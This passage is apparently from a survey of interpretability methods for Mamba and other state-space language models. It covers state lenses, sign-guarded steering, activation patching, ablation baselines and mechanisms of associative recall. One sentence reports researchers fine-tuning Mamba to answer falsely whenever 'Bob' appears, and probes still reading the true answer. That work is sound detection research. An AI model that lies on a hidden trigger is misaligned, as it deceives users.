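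Their other results fit this reading better than they fit the idea that the input is constant. The same pooled state gave 79.0% accuracy on a sentiment task whose two classes are about equally common, although they ran that test only once. They also tried the model's outputs at the end of every 32-token stretch of text. On a set of sentence pairs, these outputs were even more parallel than the final states (0.9999 against 0.9992), yet a classifier using them reached a correlation of 0.246 on the acceptability task. The best Mamba vectors reached only 0.253, so acceptability is hard to decode from any of the vectors they tested.

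A stronger decoder can recover much of the text from a model of the same size. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran a frozen 130-million-parameter Mamba on a text, then trained a second copy to reconstruct the text from the first copy's recurrent states and the contents of its short convolutions. ROUGE F1, which scores word overlap between the original and the reconstruction, was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256.

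In 256-token news texts, the reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers, and they lost tokens near the beginning of a text up to six times as often as tokens near the end. Some of the overlap may come from the decoder, a language model that can guess likely words, and the convolutions supply the last few tokens directly. Even so, 85% overlap on 128-token texts is hard to explain if the state is practically the same for every sentence.

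Hossain and colleagues used a nonlinear decoder with millions of weights, so a linear probe might not find the same words. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a linear probe can fail even when the representation is linear in the property. This can happen under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

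### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A lens decodes an activation into words without labelled examples. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the matrix the model normally applies after its last layer, to score every word in the vocabulary. The tuned lens first applies a layer-specific correction, trained to make the decoded predictions match the model's final ones.

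In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) showed that the logit lens and the tuned lens both work on Mamba's residual stream, and that the tuned lens gives better predictions at every layer. They also fine-tuned Mamba to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice", where the model answered truthfully, still picked out the correct answer from the residual stream in the "Bob" prompts.

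Neither lens applies directly to the recurrent state, because its entries don't correspond to the coordinates of the residual stream. Wang and Reid therefore adapt the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for Transformers earlier in 2026. They measure how a small change in each state entry affects the residual stream after the last layer, adding up the effects at the current token and all later ones. They average these derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia passages to get a matrix J for each layer. To read a state, they multiply it by J, apply the model's final normalisation and vocabulary matrix, and rank the words by score. The fit uses no concept labels, so it can't overfit them as a wide probe can.

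A state entry can affect the output in two ways. The layer may read it at the current token, or the entry may survive and be available at a later one. For a state of one number, let r_t be the effect through the reading at token t, and a_t the fraction of the state that survives token t. The full-path lens averages

g_t = r_t + a_{t+1} r_{t+1} + a_{t+1} a_{t+2} r_{t+2} + …

and the readout-only lens averages r_t alone. If the read map is zero now, the next token's effect is 2, and 0.9 of the state survives until then, this position contributes 0 to the readout-only lens and at least 1.8 to the full-path lens, as long as later effects aren't negative. A state that the layer only stores for later can therefore show up in the full-path lens.

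The name "readout-only" could mislead, because both lenses are averages over many positions. When Wang and Reid apply one to a particular token, it uses a typical read map instead of that token's own. A word at the top of the ranking means that a state like this one tends to push the output towards that word, but it doesn't establish that the layer is reading the word at that token.

### How well the state lens recovers concepts

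Wang and Reid tested the lens on six groups of prompts with known intermediate concepts, such as Seattle in the question about the Space Needle. They gave each concept a recovery score based on the best rank it reached in any layer. The score is roughly 1 − ½ log₁₀(rank), which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for tenth, and 0 for hundredth or lower. It doesn't depend on whether the model answers correctly.

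The table gives the average scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. All columns use Jacobian lenses, with the full-path lens applied to the state. For the scrambled version, Wang and Reid permuted the state's entries before applying the lens. This keeps the values and width the same but breaks the match between the entries and the lens. The combined version scales the decoded vectors from the state and the residual stream to equal length and adds them.

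| Task | State | Residual stream | Scrambled state | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

The state scores higher than the residual stream in every row. Scrambling removes most of the score except in poetry, where the score is low even before scrambling and about half of it remains afterward.

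The Jacobian lens overstates the state's lead over the residual stream on order of operations. The tuned lens reads the residual stream better on that task, scoring 0.666, which cuts the state's lead from 0.34 to 0.13. On typo correction and association, no readout of the residual stream scores close to the state.

The combined scores also need careful interpretation. In a separate control, Wang and Reid added a scrambled state to the intact residual stream. This should only have added noise, but the score rose above that of the residual stream alone on four of the six tasks. On poetry it reached 0.092, most of the way to the 0.114 achieved with the real state. On multihop questions it fell to 0.431, so the gain to 0.679 with the real state does depend on what the state contains.

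The state's advantage is less uniform in other models. The better of the two state lenses for each task beat the residual stream on five of six tasks in Mamba-1, five in one variant of Mamba-3, and four in another.

### Whether concepts stay in the state

The Space Needle prompt also shows a concept persisting in the state. At layer 28 of Mamba-2, Seattle ranks first in the state from the end of "Needle" onwards. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns at the last token. This is consistent with the state carrying the city across the gap, but a lens can't show that Seattle returned because of the state.

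The pattern reverses when Mamba-2 is prompted for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. The model correctly answers 5, and "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end but never enters the state lens's top 100. Wang and Reid chose both examples by hand, so neither indicates how common its pattern is.

In a broader test, the models read lists of 80 words, and the score was the number of earlier words that the state lens placed in its top five in at least one layer. Averaged over the last quarter of the list, the score was 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. The readout-only lens gave a similar 7.8 for Mamba-1. The residual stream of Pythia, a Transformer, gave 2.1, but a Transformer can also use attention to look up earlier words in a store that this lens doesn't read.

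Including more layers raises these counts steeply. Wang and Reid's first run on Mamba-1 covered only some of the layers and found 0.3 words, while a run on the full set of 63 found 7.5. The lists consist of countries, first names, surnames and cities, so a state that only made city names in general more likely could still place a few listed cities near the top. Counting how many equally plausible unlisted cities also appear there would show how much of the total is memory of the list.

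### Editing what the lens reads

If a researcher uses the lens to decode "Canada" from the state, they can try replacing it with "Brazil". Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba through its state in 2024. They averaged the difference between states from contrasting prompts and added it to the state during a new run. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

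Wang and Reid make more specific edits. For each word, the lens supplies the direction in the state that on average raises that word's final score fastest. Coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of the old and the new word's directions. If the two directions are at right angles and the state has 3 units of Canada and 1 of Brazil, it ends up with 1 and 3. But if it starts with −3 of Canada and 1 of Brazil, the exchange leaves 1 of Canada and −3 of Brazil, which is the wrong way round. Their alternative, sign-guarded steering, always moves from the old word towards the new one:

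x′ = x + |x·a| (b − a)

Here x is the state, and a and b are the unit-length directions for the old and new words. Brazil rises to 4 in both cases above.

They tested both edits on requests such as naming a country, and counted an edit as successful if the new word entered the top five predictions. When they edited only the state, sign-guarded steering succeeded in 290 of 446 trials on Mamba-1, 258 of 335 on Mamba-2 and 662 of 728 on Mamba-3. Coordinate exchange succeeded in 31, 1 and 7. Random changes of the same size as the guarded edits never succeeded on Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, and succeeded at most 10 times on Mamba-3. The two methods make edits of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap between them. But the direction of the edit clearly matters too, since reversing the guarded edit on Mamba-2 produced no successes.

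So changing the state alone can make the model name a concept. This is less surprising given that Wang and Reid derived the direction for "Brazil" from its average effect on the output score of "Brazil". The result confirms that this average effect carries over to new prompts. It doesn't show whether later layers treat Brazil as the country under discussion, so that the model would, for example, go on to give its capital.

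Two-hop questions test this. For example, a prompt might describe Einstein without naming him and ask for his first name. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer changes from "Albert" to "Isaac", not to "Newton". The table shows the results of sign-guarded steering on 90 such questions.

| Model | State only: new answer | State only: edited concept | State and residual stream: new answer | State and residual stream: edited concept |
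|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 74 |

With both edits, the models very often output the edited concept. In the Einstein example, all three output "Newton". State-only edits do this less often, but on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 they hardly ever produce the new answer either. Mamba-1's single success is no improvement, because one of each model's 90 answers already counted as "new" before any edit. Mamba-1's state edits covered only 12 layers in this test, compared with 33 in the naming test. The questions were also hard for these models, which answered only 20 to 27 of them correctly without any edit.

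Mamba-3 is the exception. Editing its state produced the new answer 16 times, but editing the residual stream as well reduced that to zero. In one trial, the edit replaced an elephant with a snake, which changed the right answer to "tongue". The state edit gave "tongue", and the joint edit gave "snake". The joint edit gave the edited concept in 11 of the 16 trials where the state edit had succeeded. Editing the residual stream alone also never produced the new answer, and it gave the edited concept 63 times. A plausible explanation is that the residual edit promotes the concept's own word so strongly that it outranks the answer, but Wang and Reid saved only the predicted tokens and leave the cause open.

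The better lens varied between tests, and a concept has no single best direction, even within one state. With an older, unguarded form of the edit, directions from the readout-only lens redirected 19 of the 90 answers on Mamba-3, and those from the full-path lens redirected 12. On Mamba-1, with all 33 layers covered, the figures were 7 and 1. In the naming test on Mamba-2, the full-path lens did better, with 258 successes to the readout-only lens's 188.

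How well a lens reads a concept is also a poor predictor of whether an edit will redirect the answer. On multihop questions, the combined readout scored 0.679 for Mamba-2 and 0.484 for Mamba-3, but state edits produced the new answer 2 times on Mamba-2 and 16 times on Mamba-3. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from the state throughout Mamba-2's middle layers, all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may have relied on parts of the state outside those directions, or on a copy of the concept in the residual stream.

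## Designing a patch or an ablation

Steering a state along a lens direction shows that the state can change an answer. To find out which component normally supplies the answer, researchers usually insert activations from another real prompt, and their choice of prompt largely determines what they can find.

### From a pair of prompts to a restored gap

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied the standard procedure to a Mamba-1 model with 2.8 billion parameters. One example is the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completes with "basketball".

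1. Build a second prompt that differs in one fact. Replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé changes the right answer to "soccer" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
2. Run both prompts. The Jordan prompt gives the clean run, whose activations the researcher saves, and the Pelé prompt gives the corrupted run.
3. Run the Pelé prompt again, overwriting one activation with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
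4. Rescale the probability of "basketball" in the same way as the normalised logit difference:

restored share = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after the patch. The patch has restored 0.45 of the 0.75 gap, or 60%. With log-probabilities, the same patch restores 83% of the gap, so a share is hard to interpret without its scale. Shares are also unreliable when the gap is small. If the three probabilities were 0.12, 0.10 and 0.16, the share would be 300%, and a few such pairs could dominate an average. Sen Sharma and colleagues mostly avoided small gaps by choosing facts that the model knew and replacement subjects with a different answer.

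The two subjects may have different numbers of tokens, so the patch has to match positions by role, pairing the last token of one subject with the last token of the other, and the end of one prompt with the end of the other.

A patch can only reveal components that respond differently to the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation traces the language of the prompt, while changing the ending from "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces which attribute the model looks up. A component that makes the model name some sport would be equally active on prompts about Jordan and Pelé, so patching between them would not reveal it.

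In the three-friends task, a pair of prompts meant to reveal state readouts should differ in who went to the office but end with the same words.

### Restoring a corrupted run or corrupting a clean one

The same patch can also go from the Pelé run into the Jordan run, to measure how much of the clean answer it destroys. This tests whether the activation is necessary when everything else is intact, whereas restoring tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back when everything else is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

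The earlier two-by-two example, in which a cue switches on a readout, shows why. The readout's output was 2.5 with the cue and history A, and 0.5 with history B and no cue. Here the first is the clean run and the second is the corrupted run.

| Patch | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restore history A in the corrupted run | 0.5 | None |
| Restore the cue in the corrupted run | −1.5 | Moves away from the clean value |
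| Put history B into the clean run | −1.5 | Destroys the clean output |
| Remove the cue from the clean run | 0.5 | Destroys the clean output |

When the answer needs two ingredients together, restoring one at a time reveals neither, while corrupting one at a time reveals both. The opposite happens when two components hold copies of the same name and either copy is enough. Restoring one copy brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show less than a third of the original component's contribution.

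High restored shares can also mislead, because a patched activation includes the effects of all the computation that produced it. In *Refit the Probe*, patching the last layer's output at the answering position restored exactly 100% of the gap, which was guaranteed because nothing after that layer mixes information between tokens. A large share near the end of a network shows only that the answer is already present at that point.

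### Choosing a replacement value

An ablation needs no second prompt that differs in a chosen fact, but it still needs a value to put in the component's place.

| Ablation | Replacement | How it can create an unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component may never output zero |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set | The average may lie between the values that occur |
| Resample | Its value on an unrelated input | The value is real but doesn't fit the rest of the run |

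The step size illustrates the first two problems. Setting Δ to zero makes exp(ΔA) equal to 1 and the write equal to 0, so the channel ignores the token and keeps its old state unchanged. This is a specific behavior, so zero is a poor stand-in for "no contribution". For the second problem, suppose a channel with A = −1 uses a step size of 0.01 at half of its tokens and 3 at the other half. It normally keeps either 99% or 5% of its old state. Replacing the step size with its mean, about 1.5, makes the channel keep 22% at every token, which it never does in normal operation.

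Mean ablation can also fail to remove anything. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that if a researcher averages activations separately at each position, the "mean" at a position that only one prompt reaches is that prompt's own activation. The paper instead uses one shared value for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. It also introduces a fourth kind of ablation, in which an optimiser chooses the constant that does the least damage.

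Resample ablation and patching use values that the model produces, but replacing only part of an activation can still create a combination that never occurs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Unless the activations fill a box lined up with the coordinates, enough patches of this kind will produce an activation outside the normal range. The same can happen when a researcher swaps some entries of a recurrent state and leaves the others.

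Moving activations outside their normal range isn't always harmful. If the next computation is insensitive to the direction of the change, its result stays the same. But Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested. A change to the state that has no effect on the output at one token may still affect the output at a later token, because the read map can differ between tokens.

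It is more troubling when a patch succeeds for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can happen when the patched direction combines two unrelated ones. In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for "Lucas" and −1 for "Lauren", but it has no effect on later layers. The second does affect later layers, but it is always 0. A researcher patches the Lauren run, at (−1, 0), to match the Lucas run, at (1, 0), along the diagonal. This adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and can push the answer towards "Lucas", although the model never used either coordinate to choose between the names.

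### Controlling for the size of the change

Even a replacement within the normal range disturbs the residual stream, and some positions may be sensitive to any disturbance. A size-matched control tests for this by repeating the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen units or directions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a stricter version that matches the length of the change.

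MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine state-space blocks with attention blocks. Kousar and Zia mean-ablated each of the 12 blocks in the smallest model and measured its accuracy on 50,000 images. Replacing a block's output x with its mean adds the vector (mean − x) to the residual stream. As a control, they shuffled that vector's entries across channels, using the same shuffle for every image. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

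Ablating an attention block called L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block. But shuffling the ablation's changes across channels lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average over ten shuffles, and flipping the signs of random channels instead lowered it by 1.35 points. So the drop from ablating L2B4 doesn't show that the model needs what the block computes.

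The difference between real and shuffled damage averaged −0.016 points across all 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Only one block did significantly more damage than its control, by 0.19 points. The same test found larger differences in two image models without state-space blocks, up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T, so it can detect a block's specific contribution.

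This doesn't make MambaVision's blocks interchangeable with noise, because removing any one of them lowers the score by only 0.34 points on average, so any difference from the control would be small. As a share of the total drop, the block-specific part was about as large as in Swin-T. This part was also much clearer when Kousar and Zia removed several blocks together. Ablating all six attention blocks lowered the score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate effects. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when the shuffles preserved the alignment between blocks. Ablating the six state-space blocks together caused a drop of 3.9 points, compared with 1.8 for their control.

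Controls also need checking. One Swin-T block's specific effect appeared to be 1.65 points with a single shuffle, but fell to 0.32 with ten. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into channels whose values are normally small. The sign-flip control avoids this by keeping each channel's magnitude.

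Resample ablation did more damage than mean ablation in MambaVision, as would be expected from the larger change it makes. Two independent samples are typically √2 times as far from each other as one sample is from the mean, so comparing a resampled component with a mean-ablated one also compares changes of different sizes.

### Reading and writing the same tensor

Researchers often probe a layer and then intervene where the probe did well. This only makes sense if both operations use the same tensor. In the Mamba implementation that *Refit the Probe* uses, a block returns two tensors, its own output and the residual stream from before the block adds that output. The residual stream after the block is their sum.

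Saving only the second tensor gives the stream one block too early. The error is 0.31 of the length of the correct vector in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. The code runs without raising an exception, and a probe may still score well on the wrong vector. The mistake is worst in the last layers, where researchers often report that a property becomes readable.

*Refit the Probe* avoids the mismatch by reading and writing the stream after each block. If the block's output is m, the earlier stream is r and the desired new stream is v, the code replaces m with v − r so that the sum is v. A similar mismatch can occur in transformers. In the software for Pythia, only the last entry in the list of hidden states has gone through the final normalisation. The paper could not report one comparison at Pythia's last layer because the probe had read the normalised tensor while the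 ablation changed the unnormalised one.

Intervening inside a layer is also difficult because the standard Mamba code computes the whole recurrence in a fused kernel, a single GPU routine that doesn't expose the state after each token. To overwrite the state partway through a text, a researcher may need to rewrite the recurrence in ordinary PyTorch, which is slower but lets them change any step. *Refit the Probe* needed a PyTorch version to remove the short convolution, because the fused kernel doesn't accept a convolution one token wide.

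The intact and altered models should run on the same implementation. In *Refit the Probe*, small models trained with plain PyTorch reached 75.4% on the odd-or-even counting task and 51.4% on the bracket task, compared with 77.3% and 52.4% for models using the official kernel. Differences of this size could mask an ablation effect of two points.

### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sen Sharma and colleagues used the restored share to trace 400 facts like the Michael Jordan one through their model's 64 layers. Patching the residual stream worked at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, where the restored share jumped to about 1 after layer 46. The late result is unsurprising because a patch there brings in almost the whole clean computation. The early result is more informative because the model still has to move what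 the patch restored to the end of the prompt.

They then patched parts of the layers, ten layers at a time. The output of the recurrence, before the output gate multiplies it, had a strong effect only at the late site. The gate's effect was slightly stronger at the early site but very weak overall. They also restored the residual stream at one token while keeping one part of every layer at that token at its corrupted value. At the subject's last token, keeping the gate corrupted reduced the recovery more than keeping the recurrence corrupted did. Processing the subject therefore seems to depend on both branches of the layer, whereas attention and the other modules of a Transformer divide this work more cleanly.

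To see how information leaves a token, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the input to its short convolution, in chosen layers, with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops the token from passing information to any later position through the convolution or the recurrence in those layers. On 700 facts, blocking the subject's tokens reduced the probability of the right answer in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48. Blocking the other words reduced the probability most in the early-middle layers, by up to half.

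Layers 43 to 48 are therefore a natural place to look for state readouts. But the intervention blocks both the convolution and the recurrent state, and "Jordan" is only two words before the end of its prompt, so a single four-token convolution could carry information from it to the final position.

Layers 43 to 48 of 64 also match fairly well the later-middle layers where Endy and colleagues' knockouts did damage by cutting the subject off from the last token. That pattern held in models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

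The two studies differ on which layers use the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played". Endy and colleagues found that the last token depended on these words mainly in the later layers, while Sen Sharma and colleagues found the dependence in the early-middle layers. Their different interventions may explain this. Averaging away a word's input blocks its effect on every later token, while a knockout removes only its direct link to the last token. A relation word could influence its neighbours in earlier layers and the last token in later ones, although neither study tested this.

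A knockout that blocks one layer may have no effect if the information passes through several, and one that blocks many layers shows only roughly where the information passes. Endy and colleagues usually block a window of nine layers, or 37.5% of their smallest model's layers, and they recommend narrower windows for small models.

### Why one path is hard to cut

In a Transformer, a researcher can stop token q from attending to token k in a given layer by setting one score to minus infinity in each of that layer's attention heads. Token q then gets no information directly from token k in that layer, but every other token can still attend to k.

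A recurrent model writes token k into the state once, and every later token depends on that write, so deleting it to remove k's effect on a later token q also affects the others, including those between k and q. To cut only the path from k to q, the researcher has to leave the state unchanged and subtract k's contribution, w_{q,k} x_k, from the output at q. This subtraction is exact because the recurrence adds up its inputs linearly.

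Subtracting x_k's contribution from the state doesn't fully remove token k, because the short convolution also mixes k into x_{k+1}, x_{k+2} and x_{k+3}. If a channel's convolution gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the current token and the three before it, the subtraction removes only the part of k with weight 0.4. The other three parts still enter the state through the next three inputs. The SiLU nonlinearity prevents an exact calculation of how much of each later input came from k, as it does in Pitorro and Treviso's decomposition.

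When Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted only the direct term, the model could often still use token k, both when copying text and when recalling facts, so they averaged the token's input instead. Endy and colleagues reply that zeroing the term reproduces the patterns known from Transformers. Both results can be right. A knockout that lowers the probability of the answer shows that the removed term mattered, but if nothing changes, the information may still have arrived through the next three tokens. Zeroing an entry also affects one channel in Mamba-1 but a whole head in Mamba-2.

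### Ablating channels that support serial recall

Factual recall depends on what a model learned in training as well as on the prompt. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested memory for the prompt alone. They repeated one token several times among random tokens and ended the prompt with that token. Models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier, a tendency called serial recall.

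To find the channels responsible, Bajaj and colleagues scored each channel by multiplying its value by the gradient of the correct token's log-probability, taking the absolute value and averaging over prompts. These channels are coordinates of what a layer adds to the residual stream, not the channels of the recurrence. The researchers then set the highest-scoring channels to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random channels. The table shows the fall in the average probability of the tokens that had followed the repeated one, so a negative number means that the probability rose.

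| Channels zeroed | Mamba, high-scoring | Mamba, random | Falcon-Mamba, high-scoring | Falcon-Mamba, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.8% | −91.7% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 6.2% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 58.3% | 90.4% | 38.5% |

The results are clearest when 5% of channels are ablated: ablating the high-scoring channels removes nearly all of the recall, while ablating random ones removes little. At 10%, random ablation removes more than half of the recall in Mamba, so much of the damage is no longer specific to the high-scoring channels. At 1%, random ablation nearly doubles the recall probability in Mamba and does more harm than targeted ablation in Falcon-Mamba. In RecurrentGemma, a recurrent model of a different design, targeted ablation also does more damage than random ablation at 5% and 10%, but not at 1%.

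The control matches the number of channels but not the size of the change. Because the score multiplies a channel's value by its gradient, it favours channels with large values, and zeroing them moves the residual stream further than zeroing typical ones. Shuffling or flipping the signs of the same change, as Kousar and Zia do, would show how much of the gap at 5% comes from that difference. Even with that control, the ablation wouldn't show whether the copied token came from the recurrent state or through the convolutions, because a channel of the layer's output combines the old state with the current input.

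## Separating the short convolution from the recurrent state

A researcher has to patch inside the layer to distinguish what came through the short convolution from what the layer read from its state. Most of this work concerns recall, in which the model has to bind each key to its value when the pair appears and retrieve the value when the key appears again. The convolution reaches only three tokens back, so it can't retrieve a distant value, but it could do the binding.

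### Thirty-two pairs and a corrupted key

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small two-layer models from scratch on associative recall. In this task, a model is given a list of key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by a key, such as "C", and must output that key's value, "3". The pairings are random, so a model can't learn them in advance. Each prompt had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, and the training set had about 100,000 prompts. They tried residual stream widths from 16 to 256 and kept the best learning rate for each.

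They then corrupted the queried key where it stood in the list, which left the query with nothing to match. Following the usual patching procedure, they restored the residual stream between the two layers at one position at a time. They call the layers 0 and 1, so the patch went into the input of layer 1. The position that brings the answer back shows how far the information has travelled by then:

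- At the value, it means that layer 0 has copied the key onto its neighbour, where layer 1 can find it. This is induction, the usual solution in Transformers.
- At the query, it means that layer 0 has already delivered the answer to the end of the prompt.
- At the key, it means that nothing has moved yet and layer 1 does all the work.

The table shows the probability of the right answer, in percent, at width 256. Based alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that takes little compute, DeltaNet is a recurrent model with a different update rule, and Hyena uses long convolutions.

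| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

With the key corrupted, Mamba does little better than picking one of the 32 values at random, which would be right 3.1% of the time. Restoring the value's position doesn't improve Mamba's accuracy, but restoring the query's position restores it fully.

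This looked like direct retrieval from the state. Layer 0 moved the answer to the query in one step, and the residual stream at the value never carried the key. Most of the pairs are far outside the convolution's window at the query, so the answer must have come from layer 0's state. The single-layer results are consistent with this: a one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version, while one-layer attention and Based models failed. In one two-layer Mamba, of width 32, layer 1 performed the whole task. Its answer probability was 74.4%, and restoring the key's position recovered 70.9%.

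### Looking inside the layer

Patches between the layers can't show how layer 0 binds a key to its value. If it does so inside its own state, the pairing may not appear in the residual stream at the value's position. Restoring layer 1's input at that position also can't repair what layer 0 has already stored.

Arora and colleagues trained Mamba with convolutions four, three, two and one token wide, and with no convolution. Performance was near zero with no convolution or a width of one, and jumped at a width of two.

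This follows from the update rule. The layer computes everything it writes at a token, Δ_t B_t x_t, from the convolution's output at that token. In layer 0, with a window of one token, the output at "3" contains no information about the "C" before it. The state can accumulate both tokens, but nothing links them, because the write map can't depend on what the state already holds. With a window of two tokens, the layer can write "3" using a write map that encodes "C", and a read map computed from the query "C" can later retrieve it.

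A convolution may not be enough, since Hyena has one and still does badly. The ablation also compares separately trained models, so it doesn't show what the convolution does in a model that works.

Arora and colleagues loaded their trained Mambas into a plain PyTorch version, corrupted the key again and restored the convolution's output at a single position. In nine of the ten models that performed well enough to test, the information about the key was in layer 0's convolution output at the next key (the "F" in "C 3 F 9"). In the tenth, which had width 32, it was in layer 1, at the value.

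The layer can store a pair at the next key because a four-token window at "F" covers "F", "3", "C" and the token before. Each channel has its own convolution weights, so some channels can pass on the key from two tokens back and others the value from one token back. The layer can then write both into its state in one step. Arora and colleagues call this induction too, because it has the same two stages, although both take place inside one layer. On this reading, the convolution binds the key to its value, and the state-space part retrieves the value. The first set of patches correctly located the source of the answer but did not reveal the binding.

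A model can't always bind a key to its value at the next key. A two-token window at "F" doesn't include "C", so models with that window have to bind the pair somewhere else, presumably at the value, as in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. A researcher looking for the binding therefore has to try several positions. Restoring the convolution's output only at the value would have missed the binding in nine of Arora and colleagues' ten models.

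### When the key and the value are not neighbours

A fixed window suits a task in which every value directly follows its key. Arora and colleagues also built a task without this fixed spacing, called Associative Treecall. They generated a tree of symbols from a random grammar with 20 symbols and wrote it out as a string, in which each parent comes after its children at a varying distance. The query is a child and the answer is its parent.

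The ordinary Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at every width, and the patches between the layers again indicated direct retrieval. But Mamba could also learn this task without its convolution, though not quite as well. At width 256, the version without the convolution scored 93.4%, ahead of Based at 92.2%. In this version, unlike the ordinary Mamba, restoring the residual stream at the value recovered most of the answer. Layer 0 had carried the child forward to its parent, and layer 1 fetched the pair from there.

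That is the two-layer induction found in attention models. Without a convolution, only the recurrent state can move information between tokens, so the state performed both steps, one in each layer. The architecture therefore allows more than one way to divide the steps among its components, and training determines which one the model uses.

It is less clear why Mamba didn't find this solution on the ordinary recall task. Arora and colleagues point to the varying distances, which a short, fixed filter handles badly. That explains why a convolution is less useful for trees, but a two-layer solution should also work for neighbouring pairs. The tasks also differ in vocabulary size, with 20 symbols versus 8,192. In addition, the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others, so a model can partly guess. Either difference could make the two-layer solution easier to learn.

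Guessing doesn't seem to explain the patching results themselves. In a further experiment, Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs from training. Accuracy on the withheld pairs was much lower (68.1% against 95.6% for attention at width 256), but patching still indicated largely the same mechanisms.

### Names in a pretrained Mamba

All of those models were small and learned a single artificial task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso analyzed a pretrained model, the 370-million-parameter Mamba, in a similar way, using the prompts about three friends. Removing whole layers had suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important. They next asked which layers need to move information between tokens.

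To block this movement in a layer, they fed its convolution the values from a prompt with a different name. Since the convolution comes before the state, the wrong name reaches the state too. They blocked every layer, then unblocked them one by one, each time choosing the layer that restored the most accuracy, until accuracy was back at about 90%. Layer 39 was always unblocked first, and layer 15 was also in every final set of unblocked layers. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of these sets, apparently because it mostly processes each token separately.

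In layer 39, the trace of a name in the state began one token after the name, for example at the comma after "Isaac". Either an earlier layer had copied the name onto the comma, or layer 39's convolution had shifted it. Patching the convolution's whole output at the comma wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the output would contain the name either way.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore patched the terms of the convolution separately. At the comma, the filter adds one term each from the comma itself, the token before it and the token two back. They found that the term from one token back mattered, as expected if layer 39 did the shifting. If an earlier layer had moved the name, the comma's own term would have mattered instead.

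The shift resembles the one in the recall models, which brings a key together with its value. But here the model needs to fetch the name itself, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why it moves the name first.

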